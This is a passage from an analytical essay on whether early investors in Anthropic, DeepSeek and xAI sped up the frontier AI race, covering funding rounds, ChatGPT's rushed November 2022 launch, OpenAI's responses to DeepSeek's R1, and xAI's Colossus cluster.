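|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn and others, 2021 | $124 million | Whether the new lab could start at a useful size | Disputed |
| FTX and others, 2022 | $580 million | Whether it could train models close to the best | Doubtful, since one buyer supplied most of it |
| Google and the Spark round, 2023 | $300 million and $450 million | Whether it could keep up after ChatGPT | Probably in part, though most venture firms declined |
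| Amazon's and Google's billions, to early 2025 | About $10 billion in all | At first whether it could afford the next models, later how large it got | Partly by each other |
| The round of March 2025 | $3.5 billion | Size and speed | Almost certainly |

The last two columns are judgements. The first row matters most because, without some money in 2021, FTX and Amazon would have had no company to invest in.

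### Whether venture firms would have paid in 2021

Two of Tallinn's comments on the first round seem to contradict each other. In 2023 he told Semafor he had thought it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but also that "this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed up development. He later wrote in an online discussion that the founders would certainly have raised the same sum at least as easily without him and Moskovitz, and might even have got a better price for their shares.

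The two statements are compatible. The first is about what a new lab does to the race, and the second is about whether the lab needed Tallinn's money, so someone can believe both that Anthropic made the race worse and that it would have existed anyway. In the formula for a funder's effect, Tallinn was claiming a replacement probability close to 100%, which would make the other terms almost irrelevant.

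He reasoned that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that in most alternative histories venture capital firms would have backed Anthropic from the start, as they backed several other companies founded by people from OpenAI. He thought the founders had picked investors like him because they did not want venture firms' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. He conceded that being able to point to investors who shared their aims may have helped the founders recruit their first staff, though he was unsure of this.

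People who tried to raise the money, however, remember investors being reluctant. Forbes reports that venture capitalists "weren't sold on Anthropic" in 2021, when it had no product or revenue and wanted hundreds of millions of dollars. Daniela Amodei told the magazine that AI was not then seen as an exciting investment. Anjney Midha, an early investor in Anthropic, has talked about 21 venture capitalists who said no, according to the programme notes for The Twenty Minute VC's *Anjney Midha*. Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, a summary of the same interview, adds that he introduced the founders to 22 firms, that most of them asked what GPT-3 was, and that the founders cut their target from $500 million to $100 million. The summary isn't very reliable, since it also mixes up the first round with Amazon's much later investment, but Forbes's "hundreds of millions" fits the $500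 million target.

Matt Clifford, whose firm Entrepreneur First funds new companies, wrote about Anthropic in the week it launched. In Thoughts in Between's *TiB 167*, he said it had almost become conventional wisdom that start-ups could not usefully compete with DeepMind and OpenAI on AGI. The same newsletter introduced an interview with Ash Fontana, a venture capitalist who thought people could still build general AI companies, though nothing suggests that he would have funded a frontier lab.

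All the witnesses have some reason to slant their accounts. Tallinn's version clears him of speeding up a race he considers dangerous. Midha's version makes him look like the one investor with foresight. His former firm's profile, a16z's *Anjney Midha*, likewise describes him as someone who believes early "when everyone thinks it's crazy". But Tallinn named no firm that was ready to invest, while Midha's claim is specific and agrees with what Clifford wrote at the time. It's also hard to see why the founders would have met 22 venture firms if they were determined to avoid venture capital. They may have changed their minds after the refusals, or wanted some venture money but not control by venture firms.

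The founders might have raised the money without Tallinn, even at a rate of one acceptance in 22. If every further firm had an independent 1 in 22 chance of agreeing, another 22 meetings would have given them a 64% chance of at least one more yes. The true figure is probably lower, because venture investors talk to each other and tend to share doubts. One yes would also not have been enough. Spark's largest cheque ever was the $75 million it invested in 2023, and it would have taken two investments of that size to cover $124 million.

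The founders also had little time. One of those who left with Amodei later explained that the cost of training frontier models was going to keep rising, so anyone who wanted to start a competitor was "on a clock". If they had spent a year looking for money, training would have cost more and their team might have been smaller. Tallinn is probably right that people with their record would have raised some money eventually, but his "certainly" seems too strong for $124 million by May 2021.

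The companies that he offered as a comparison are also a poor guide to that year. The best-known labs that other OpenAI leaders have started with venture money date from 2024 or later, after ChatGPT had changed what investors would pay for. (Whether Anthropic itself helped bring about that later boom is a separate matter.)

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that distinguished companies that build products for the market from companies that do safety research and address the dangers of AGI for the public good. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market, according to a Wall Street Journal report in To Vima (2026). If venture firms seeking a quick return had funded Anthropic, they might have pushed it to give the market more weight. This strengthens the concerned investors' case, because their money may have made the lab more careful even if it would have been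 founded without them.

### Wei Dai's refusal

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for an early proposal for digital money, turned down an opportunity to invest in Anthropic. He later said he mainly wanted to avoid signalling approval of its plans and its views on safety, and to stay out of activities he thought raised the risk of human extinction. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. None of these reasons depends on his money making a difference, so the replacement argument doesn't apply to them. Anthropic got its funding without him, which suggests that he, at least, was replaceable.

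Tallinn mentioned this refusal in the same discussion as his claim about venture money. He thought his critics were wrong to suppose that AI would have arrived much more slowly without his investments. But he accepted that their criticism was fair if investors should judge their whole policy rather than a single act. His own policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and he had noticed that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tallinn co-founded, behaved similarly.

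Tallinn linked this criticism to functional decision theory, under which people should choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons as they do. On this view, he should ask what would happen if every similar investor refused. Wei Dai did not want credit for this argument. He said he was too confused about how to apply the theory in practice to rely on it, and guessed that different people's decisions have very little of the logical connection it requires. Tallinn replied that he had used the term loosely, for the habit of thinking about policies and how they would apply to people like him. Wei Dai doubted that the two of them were alike in the relevant way. He suspected that, for a typical human decision, hardly anyone except exact copies of a person would count as reasoning alike. Another participant argued that the theory could only link a person's choice to the choices of others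 who also believe in it.

The group question matters even to someone who rejects the theory, because concerned investors influence each other in ordinary ways. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, advised Moskovitz to invest. Tallinn talked to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on the dangers of AI, before he invested. The 21 refusals that Midha describes are most relevant to the case where the whole group declined. They are weak evidence about whether Tallinn alone was replaceable, since Moskovitz and the others might have put in his share.

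One critic in the discussion thought that the wider community of people worried about AI could have refused to support Anthropic in any way, beyond withholding money. Anthropic could then have lost much of the pool it hired from. He admitted that this would have alienated the founders, and that the community would have lost its influence over the company and any profits.

The profits are a large part of Tallinn's case for investing, because he intended to spend them on safety. They could be very large. Forbes values the stake Spark bought for $75 million in 2023 at about $3 billion, a 40-fold gain in three years. Tallinn added that his donations matter most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should be worth most. He admitted that shares in a private company are hard to sell, so if dangerous AI came very soon, he might not be able to turn them into grants in time.

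This defence depends on the replacement argument. If the lab would not have started without the concerned investors, those investors would have to weigh the donations against any harm from the extra competition.

### What OpenAI lost

An estimate of Anthropic's effect also has to subtract what its founders would have done elsewhere. Many of them had worked on the language models that made OpenAI a leader. Tom Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper, Daniela Amodei had helped lead the language project, and four of the founders had written the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed how language models improve with more data and computing power. Some people credit Dario Amodei with pioneering the GPT-3 project, according to Big Technology's *The making of Dario Amodei*. Yasmin Razavi, who led Spark's investment, told Forbes that investing had been a leap of faith, "but this was the team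 that built GPT-3".

OpenAI kept other people who could do this work, including Alec Radford, who had laid the groundwork for the GPT series, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. About 16 months passed between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The departures may have slowed OpenAI down, but GPT-4 was also a much larger and more expensive project, so the longer gap is weak evidence that they did.

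A lack of investors probably would not have kept the group at OpenAI. To Vima describes years of quarrels about credit, promotions and who could work on which project. Near the end, Sam Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would accept nothing less than reporting directly to the board, and that he could not work with Greg Brockman. If no money had come, he might have negotiated better terms with Altman, or he might have gone back to Google, where he had worked before OpenAI, and taken some of the others with him.

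In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader takes less care when its lead over the second team shrinks. OpenAI's lead in language models would have shrunk if the group had joined Google, even without a new lab. So a funder who refused to back Anthropic in 2021 could count on having one fewer separate company that might release a product, but could not count on keeping OpenAI comfortably ahead.

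### Two weeks in November 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The second funding round closed at about that time, so most of the money for the first Claude probably came from the $124 million raised in the first round.

Some OpenAI employees were also building what they called a "super-assistant", and the co-founder John Schulman was separately working on a way to chat with the company's models. Managers considered a March 2023 launch for an assistant, together with GPT-4, their next large model. In mid-November 2022, they heard rumours of Anthropic's project. According to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), Altman told his staff to drop that schedule and release a chatbot quickly. One person recalled the sudden feeling that "we got to ship this in two weeks".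 OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

Reuters gave this account more than three years after the event, citing four unnamed people. By then both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which made a story about a long feud timely. But other accounts of the launch are fairly consistent with it. OpenAI staff quoted in TechYes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024) remember that some colleagues wanted to wait for GPT-4 and thought a chatbot was risky, partly because Facebook had just withdrawn its Galactica bot for generating false research. Barrington Hills Observer's *The race to dominate A.I* (2023) reports that OpenAI called ChatGPT a "low key research preview" internally while its researchers concentrated on more advanced technology. OpenAI would probably have prepared for longer if it had expected a huge success.

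If the plan for March would otherwise have held, the rumour brought OpenAI's chatbot forward by about three and a half months. Even then, it changed little about the technology, because OpenAI already had the language model and a working chat interface and had to decide when to release them to the public. Without the rumour about Anthropic, managers might still have moved the release forward because of a rumour about Google, or delayed it after seeing what happened to Galactica.

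Anthropic had chosen not to release the model that worried Altman. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, later co-wrote a paper that praised this choice as a way to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. According to the paper, Anthropic showed restraint by waiting until another company had put out a similar product. But OpenAI had no way to know how long Anthropic would wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms in such cases find it harder to hold back because they can't see what their rivals are doing. Anthropic's restraint delayed its own chatbot but, if the Reuters account is right, did not delay OpenAI's.

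A competitor also doesn't have to be very close to have this effect. Daily Sabah says Anthropic then took about three years to catch up with OpenAI. In the Armstrong model, a team that far behind should have little influence on how carefully the leader behaves. But the leader can only act on what it believes about its rivals, and in November 2022 OpenAI had little more than rumours.

If Anthropic's founders had needed another nine months to raise their money and everything else had moved back with it, the first Claude would have arrived in early 2023, and Altman would have heard no rumour in November 2022. Even if the lab had gone on to be just as successful, the late money would have had the same effect on ChatGPT's release date as no money at all.

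### Three to five months

People who worry about AI argued over the size of this effect in 2023, after Karnofsky published a "playbook" for reducing the risk from AI that included building a successful and careful AI lab. A commenter objected that the playbook left out the harm such a lab could do by making the race worse. He guessed that over the previous nine months Anthropic's existence had led to two significant product features and shortened AI timelines by three to five months. He based the second figure mostly on the release dates of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which he thought OpenAI had brought forward because of Anthropic.

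The commenter distrusted the claim that somebody else would have done the same thing, because it assumes too much certainty about what would have happened and ignores indirect effects. For example, a new lab can show investors that competition is possible and so attract money to more labs. He also denied that the frontier was crowded, because in his view almost nobody else had released anything at OpenAI's and Anthropic's level, and Google had not been a serious competitor for months. Without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed longer with ChatGPT, and later with a GPT-4 that lacked its extra tools.

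Karnofsky agreed that the effect was real but thought it was small, because he expected the field to have many players. He mainly objected that launching a product some months early does not take as many months off the time to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He asked what would have happened if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back but released GPT-4 on the same date. Research would have continued in the meantime. The companies already competing had enough money to work at close to full speed for those few months, so new investors would have added little.

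GPT-4 would also have been just as impressive when it came out. Karnofsky described two ways investors might behave. If their enthusiasm builds from the first big success, an earlier ChatGPT brings all the later investment forward. If they respond to the quality of the best available AI, ChatGPT's date hardly matters once GPT-4 arrives. He guessed that their actual behavior was somewhere in between. But an early ChatGPT also got policymakers' attention sooner, and he thought regulation depended more than research did on how long people had been paying attention.

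The commenter replied that these effects compound, because earlier AI helps researchers build later AI and attracts money and talent, so getting a product N months sooner should shorten timelines by at least N months. Karnofsky could not see why. If several events would have happened before transformative AI anyway, and each happens three months sooner, the whole sequence finishes at most three months sooner.

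Later reporting supports one of Karnofsky's important assumptions. OpenAI had planned to release its assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023, and none of the accounts of the November rush suggests that it moved GPT-4's release as well. The commenter's claim about features is also weaker than it looked, because TechYes reports that OpenAI was already developing tools such as Code Interpreter, which lets a model write and run programs, before it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore did not need Anthropic's example to come up with these tools, though competition may have changed when customers got them.

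Karnofsky's claim that research was already going at nearly full speed is less convincing. The journalist Karen Hao has reported that after GPT-3 came out, Google's Jeff Dean proposed that the company combine its separate efforts and train one giant model, but that Google's leaders did not adopt the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them. Google had plenty of money and computers in 2022 but had divided them among several projects. The date of ChatGPT's release therefore seems to have affected Google's research as well as its products, though perhaps by no more than the three and a half months by which ChatGPT came early.

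The disagreement is about how much of an early launch carries over into research. ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, 104 days before GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023. If a tenth of that time carried over, Anthropic's influence on the launch shortened timelines by about 10 days. If all of it did, timelines shortened by 104 days, which is within the commenter's range. A funder in 2021 would have to multiply these figures by the chance that nobody else would have funded Anthropic in time. If that chance was 20%, a number invented for illustration, the expected effect is between 2 and 21 days, before counting anything else Anthropic has done. No one has measured the share that carries over, and the commenter's figure was also a guess.

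Karnofsky had close ties to the company he was defending. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and had advised one of its first investors. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, had joined Anthropic's board after Tallinn argued for him. These ties don't make Karnofsky's arguments wrong, and outsiders can easily check the best of them, but his unsupported impression that the effect was small probably deserves less weight.

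Karnofsky also admitted that in mid-2022 he had been considerably more negative about the idea of a careful lab, because he worried about this kind of acceleration. By 2023 ChatGPT was out, and further acceleration seemed less harmful to him. His more relaxed view therefore applies to people who supported Anthropic after the boom had started. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried had all invested before it, when, by his own account, there was more reason to worry.

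### Rivalry since ChatGPT

Anthropic and OpenAI have influenced each other since 2023. Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models around late 2024, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. In late 2025 Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its programming tool. OpenAI then put more resources into its own tool, Codex, and into software for businesses. "It's all-out war between these guys," said Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena ranks AI models, in the Reuters report. He expects every release by one company to prompt a release by the other.

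Some of this is ordinary competition for customers. A company that moves programmers from a consumer chatbot to a coding tool changes its priorities but may not increase its total effort. But coding tools can also speed up AI research, since much of that research is writing and testing programs. A race in coding could therefore shorten timelines more than a race in advertising would. Nobody has published an estimate of how advanced OpenAI's Codex would be now without Claude Code. Claude Code was also the product of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and its link to a 2021 investment is remote.

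The rivalry also extends to finance. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI followed a week later. Three people told Reuters that Altman had clashed with his finance chief, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could meet the legal requirements so quickly, and he reportedly told her to work it out or find other bankers and lawyers. Friar has since told advisers that the leadership agrees on the timing. This is a documented case of a rival's schedule putting pressure on people whose job is to be careful, though it does not directly concern the safety of AI models.

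### A safer field or only a faster one

Some people think this speed was worth it. In a 2026 discussion, one writer argued that critics should compare the world with Anthropic to one in which OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the only frontier labs, instead of one with no lab in Anthropic's place. He doubted that AI companies in that world would cooperate as closely with Britain's AI Security Institute or do as much research on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the problem. He also said that Anthropic had acted on its own initiative in biological risk and software security. Even so, he was uncertain whether Anthropic had done more good than harm.

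He also expected that AI safety would get hundreds of billions of dollars that it would otherwise lack. Such sums are imaginable because Anthropic, according to Forbes, was in talks in May 2026 to raise money at a valuation of $900 billion. But they depend on the valuation lasting and on shareholders giving away a large part of what they own. Most of that money has yet to reach anyone working on safety, whereas any speed-up from 2022 has already happened.

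In a long critical essay from 2025, a writer argued that no safety research by Anthropic's founders was important enough to make up for their part in speeding up the field. The writer, who described the essay as a one-sided case, pointed out that Anthropic had said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, but then planned a model ten times as capable as any existing one and was later among the first to release a model that could operate a computer on its own. The board had also lost Muehlhauser, its most independent safety expert, and had added executives known for making companies grow. The writer conceded that Anthropic had been less reckless than OpenAI in releasing models, but did not think this was a good enough standard.

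Amodei justifies competing by arguing that a careful lab can start a "race to the top" by making rivals copy its precautions. If he is right, Anthropic could have made other labs more cautious as well as faster. The best example is the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, in which Anthropic promised not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar policies within about eight months. They may already have been planning them, and governments were asking for such policies, but the order of events at least fits Amodei's theory.

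In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new version said it would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. The commenter on Karnofsky's playbook had predicted something like this in 2023, when he argued that a successful lab would have to give up safety principles to attract investors and staff. The change also shows how an extra competitor can weaken restraint without doing anything reckless. If each lab will pause only when it is well ahead, none will pause in a close race, and funding another lab that joins the leading group makes a close race more likely.

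The Information (2026) reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were quietly cooperating in Washington, although they are rivals and their chief executives are known to dislike each other. Two labs that take the risks seriously might get rules that one alone could not. They might also use their joint influence to get rules that suit them, and the critical essay accused Anthropic of lobbying against parts of a Californian safety bill.

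The early investors also have difficulty claiming credit for these benefits. If venture firms would have funded Anthropic anyway, as Tallinn says, then its safety research and its influence on other labs would mostly have happened without him too. This argument reduces his credit by the same proportion as his blame. The exception is whatever depended on the kind of money he offered, such as the freedom to hold Claude back for research in 2022. An investor who claims both that Anthropic would have found the money anyway and that the early investors made it safer has to show that the terms of the money, or the people who came with it, changed what Anthropic did.

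## DeepSeek and xAI: labs whose founders could pay for the start

Anthropic's founders needed outside money, so people can argue about who else would have provided it. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek in China, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI in the US after falling out with OpenAI, were rich enough to start without outside investors. An investor who disapproved of either lab could not have prevented it by declining to invest, which is good evidence for the replacement argument. But both labs also worried OpenAI, and after DeepSeek's success Sam Altman publicly promised to release some products sooner, a kind of knock-on effect that the argument does not account for.

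### How a hedge fund paid for DeepSeek

Liang made his fortune with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses computer models to trade Chinese shares. The fund managed more than ¥100 billion (about $14 billion) by 2021, according to *DeepSeek's Reported US$7–10 Billion Funding Round* (crossingriver). By January 2025, after regulatory crackdowns and losses, it reportedly managed $8 billion (Fortune, 2025). Most of that money presumably belonged to clients, so Liang could not spend it on a lab, but he could spend what High-Flyer earned by managing it.

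High-Flyer began buying computers years before it had a lab. In March 2020 it switched on Firefly One, a cluster of more than a thousand chips that cost over ¥100 million, or about $14 million. In 2021 Liang started buying Nvidia's chips by the thousand. One of his business partners told the Financial Times that Liang had talked about a 10,000-chip cluster, but that "we didn't take him seriously" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). By May 2023, when he launched DeepSeek, High-Flyer had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to Wikipedia's *Liang Wenfeng*.

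Nobody outside the company knows the total cost. At a rough price of $10,000 each, 10,000 A100s would have cost $100 million, without the buildings and networking. ChinaTalk reports that chip analyst Dylan Patel's best guess was that DeepSeek later had access to upwards of 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips. At $25,000 each, those would have cost at least $1.25 billion. DeepSeek's often-quoted figure of about $5.6 million is so much lower because it covers only the final training run of V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed R1, and leaves out all the earlier experiments. It is also based on an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip.

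Venture capital firms were reluctant to fund DeepSeek when it started, so High-Flyer paid for it, according to Wikipedia. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Liang was wary of venture capital too, because he disliked the firms' interest in quick profits and did not want to share control. It also reports that in March 2025 he still owned 84% of the company and people tied to High-Flyer owned the rest.

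The replacement probability at DeepSeek's founding was practically 100% for an outside investor but low for Liang himself. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu Lili, 2023) described Chinese start-ups that were changing direction or retreating as larger companies entered the field, while High-Flyer pressed on alone. Liang's early purchases were also hard to replace with later money, because the US banned sales of the A100 to China in October 2022. Another backer who came forward in 2023 would have had to use weaker versions of Nvidia's chips. High-Flyer's spending on chips in 2021, when nobody had asked an investor to fund a lab, was probably the money that mattered most to DeepSeek's existence.

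### January 2025, day by day

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that did about as well as OpenAI's o1. A week later Nvidia's shares fell by 17% in a day, cutting the company's value by almost $600 billion, because investors feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips. Altman then posted on X that R1 was impressive for its price and that it was invigorating to have a new competitor, adding, "We will pull up some releases." BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* gives the full text.

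To find out which releases moved, one has to know what OpenAI had planned before R1. It had said a certain amount in public.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3, its next reasoning model, and plans a smaller version, o3-mini, for around the end of January, with the full o3 "shortly after" |
| 17 January 2025 | Altman says o3-mini is final and will ship in about "a couple of weeks" |
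| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 21 January | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres |
| 23 January | OpenAI releases Operator, which uses a web browser on its own |
| 27 January | Nvidia's shares fall by 17% |
| 28 January | Altman promises to pull up some releases |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini |
| 2 February | OpenAI releases deep research, which searches the web and writes reports |
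| 6 February | OpenAI shows users more of o3-mini's reasoning |
| 16 April | OpenAI releases the full o3 |

OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, as it had planned before R1 appeared, though many people took the model as an answer to R1. Quartz had reported the end-of-January plan in December, and on 17 January, three days before R1 appeared, Windows Central quoted Altman's estimate of a "couple of weeks". *Reasoning in High Gear* explains that free users could try o3-mini too. That may have been a concession to a competitor that charged nothing for its chatbot, or OpenAI may have meant to do it anyway.

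The full o3 came out 75 days after o3-mini, which is longer than "shortly after" suggests. In February Altman said that OpenAI would not release o3 separately, and in April he reversed that. R1 may have affected OpenAI's schedule, but it did not lead OpenAI to release the full o3 early.

Deep research is the best remaining candidate. Techzine called it the answer to DeepSeek, and OpenAI launched it on a Sunday, five days after Altman's post. OpenAI published its safety report on the tool only on 25 February, more than three weeks after the first customers got access. This would fit a hurried launch, but OpenAI had never given an earlier date for deep research, so nobody can tell whether the launch was moved up, or by how much. The tool must have been nearly finished when R1 came out, because 13 days is too short to build such a product. Unless OpenAI had intended to hold it back for months,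 R1 can have brought the launch forward by only a few weeks.

So outsiders cannot match any release to the famous promise. Altman's statement is still evidence of a moved date, since he knew the schedule and said he would change it because of a competitor. But OpenAI was seeking a great deal of money when investors had begun to doubt the value of expensive AI, and a promise of better models soon would have reassured them whether or not any date changed. The rumour about Anthropic in November 2022 is better evidence, because reporters learned what OpenAI had planned before the rumour.

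### What R1 changed besides dates

R1 had a more visible effect on how OpenAI presented its models. OpenAI had hidden the reasoning o1 produced before answering, while R1 showed its own. According to Every, Altman gave "credit to R1" for changing OpenAI's mind, and on 6 February the company began to show a fuller, tidied-up version of o3-mini's reasoning. OpenAI told TechRadar that users had asked for the change (*OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1, but faces backlash*). Both explanations can be true, since users had just seen R1 show its reasoning.

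Altman also said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" in keeping its models closed (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). According to Futurism, he added that not all of his colleagues agreed and that openness was not OpenAI's highest priority at the time. Two months later OpenAI said it would publish an open model, and it did so in August. One expert told Fortune (2025) that he did not see this as a big reaction to DeepSeek. OpenAI had other reasons, such as the risk of losing outside programmers to companies whose models they could adapt.

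DeepSeek also published much of its method, so other labs could go faster by copying it, even if they felt no more pressure than before. Most models of races leave this effect out. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was still digesting several new things DeepSeek had done and hoped to use some of them, as Futurism reported. OpenAI had less to learn. Its research chief, Mark Chen, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. For OpenAI, which already had comparable models, R1 was mainly a warning about how small its lead was. Altman expected to keep "less of a lead than we did in previous years", according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a smaller lead makes a leader less careful.

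Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI expanded their spending plans instead of making the cuts that Nvidia's shareholders had feared. A week after Altman's post, Alphabet said it would spend about $75 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, compared with $52.5 billion in 2024, and in July it raised that to $85 billion. In April, Meta raised its 2025 plan from $60–65 billion to $64–72 billion. In July, OpenAI agreed with the software company Oracle to build another 4.5 gigawatts of data centres, and Altman told his staff that he expected to exceed Stargate's $500 billion, according to Axios' *OpenAI's data center ambitions collide with reality* (2025).

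R1 may not have caused these increases. OpenAI must have planned Stargate before R1 came out, since it announced the project the next day, and cloud companies had customers waiting for more capacity. But spending still rose, so the arrival of a cheap competitor did not calm the race by making everyone content with fewer chips. Altman also wrote in his memo that OpenAI's demand was "starting to strain the supply chain", which suggests that the companies were partly bidding for the same equipment in the short run.

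### Musk's money and other people's

xAI, which Musk started in 2023, makes a chatbot called Grok. Musk's own contribution is harder to isolate than Liang's, because he took outside money early. A filing from December 2023 shows that xAI had by then sold about $135 million of shares, without saying how much of this came from Musk. Investors including the venture firms Valor, Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia then put in $6 billion in May 2024, and xAI raised another $6 billion that December.

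Outsiders therefore probably paid for much of xAI's first large computing cluster, Colossus, which *Tycoons in a knife fight* estimates cost $4.5 billion. But this was still scale funding if Musk could have paid instead. His fortune was well over $100 billion, and two years earlier he had sold Tesla shares to help buy Twitter for $44 billion. He would have disliked selling more, but a lab whose founder can cover the first few billion dollars himself does not depend on any investor to get started. By Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's theory, the founder's ability to pay also makes it easier to raise money from others.

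Colossus was remarkable mainly for how fast it was built. xAI had been working with Oracle on a site in Abilene, Texas, but Musk did not want to wait until 2025. According to the technology writer M.G. Siegler, xAI replaced Oracle with other suppliers and built Colossus in a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days, though reports differed on how finished it was. xAI announced the cluster in September 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia chips and doubled that number in another 92 days, according to *SpaceX* (Heffernan, 2026), an enthusiastic article on an investment site. By 2025 Colossus had about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips and 30,000 newer ones. SemiAnalysis, Patel's research firm, considered it the largest single cluster in full operation, not counting Google's linked sites.

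Musk explained his hurry in a post that Semafor quoted: "Our fundamental competitiveness depends on being faster than any other AI company." xAI moved quickly partly by bringing in gas turbines instead of waiting for the power grid, and the turbines drew complaints about air pollution. When xAI later did the same for a second cluster, environmental and civil rights groups threatened to sue over 27 turbines that they said had no permits, according to Skidmore's *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (2026).

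### Whether rivals built faster because of Colossus

The Information reported in 2024 that the speed of the project had caused anxiety and confusion among leaders at rivals such as OpenAI, and that employees of a competing data centre company had hired a propeller plane to photograph the site. The Decoder relayed an October 2024 report that Altman was worried Microsoft could not deliver servers fast enough for OpenAI to stay ahead of xAI. OpenAI told its staff that month that it would arrange more of its own data centres.

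Most of this evidence comes from The Information, which relied on unnamed people. The articles in The Decoder, Semafor and the property publication Bisnow all rely on its reporting, so they add little independent evidence. OpenAI also signed its deal for the Abilene data centre in June 2024, according to Bisnow, about three months before xAI announced that Colossus was running. OpenAI might still have been reacting to xAI's plans, but it was short of computers anyway. The passage that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's Space Race* attributes OpenAI's search for new suppliers to Microsoft's slowness and doesn't mention xAI. When OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025, The Information again gave Microsoft's limits as one reason. It also cited Musk, but stressed his lawsuit and his closeness to President Trump more than his data centre.

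Abilene also shows how hard it is to say what a new lab adds. Siegler says Oracle's work with xAI got the site started, and that OpenAI rented it after xAI lost patience. If that is right, Musk's early demand helped create a data centre for the company he most wanted to beat, and without xAI, OpenAI might have got its computers later. This could have happened even if the two companies had not been rivals.

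The best evidence that a rival changed its plans concerns Meta. In 2025 the company began to put computing clusters in large tents, which were quicker to erect than its usual buildings. SemiAnalysis (2025) said that Meta had redesigned its data centres to put speed first, "inspired by xAI’s unprecedented time-to-market". Zuckerberg acknowledged some of this reporting a few days later, according to Quartz. The tents came after Colossus, but the claim that xAI inspired them is an analyst's judgement. Meta had its own reasons to hurry, because its latest models had disappointed people and it was spending heavily to catch up.

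Colossus probably had some effect on rivals' plans. Before xAI built it, many people in the industry assumed that a cluster of that size took years to build. A rival that learns it can build in four months what it had scheduled for two years may revise its plans even if it feels no more competitive than before. But no published document identifies an opening date that OpenAI, Meta or Google moved because of xAI, so nobody can yet say how many days' difference Colossus made.

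### When the founders' money ran short

Both founders eventually needed other people's money. In June 2026 DeepSeek raised more than $7.4 billion in its first outside round, at a valuation above $50 billion. Liang put in about $3 billion himself and other investors about $4.4 billion, based on figures in Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*.

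The terms suggest that Liang could easily have replaced any of these investors. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that most had to invest through a partnership he manages, give up voting rights and keep their stakes for five years. In April people were discussing a round of at least $300 million at a $10 billion valuation. The valuation then rose fivefold in about two months, while the terms stayed harsh. A state-backed fund kept its voting rights but invested only about $150 million, although earlier plans had it leading the round.

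DeepSeek had already released a new generation of models, V4, in April 2026, before the round closed. V4 was the largest model that anyone had yet made available to download. It runs on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and after a permanent price cut V4 Pro cost about one thirty-fifth as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for each unit of text it produced. V4's existence therefore did not depend on the new investors, though they may matter to its successors. Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* compares DeepSeek's $7.4 billion with the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May and the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March. Access to chips may limit DeepSeek more than access to investors. An analyst quoted in the article pointed out that DeepSeek had no reason to match such budgets while it could not buy the best American chips.

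xAI became too expensive even for Musk to support casually. In February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, bought it with shares in a deal that valued it at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. SpaceX's AI business had lost $6.4 billion in 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 it spent another $7.7 billion on buildings and equipment, as Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* shows. SpaceX also disclosed more than $20 billion in obligations to lease AI equipment under deals with Valor, whose founder sits on its board, Sriram reported. SpaceX's support may have been existence funding, because a separate xAI with those losses could have dropped out of the frontier. It was also money that Musk could direct more easily than any outside investor's.

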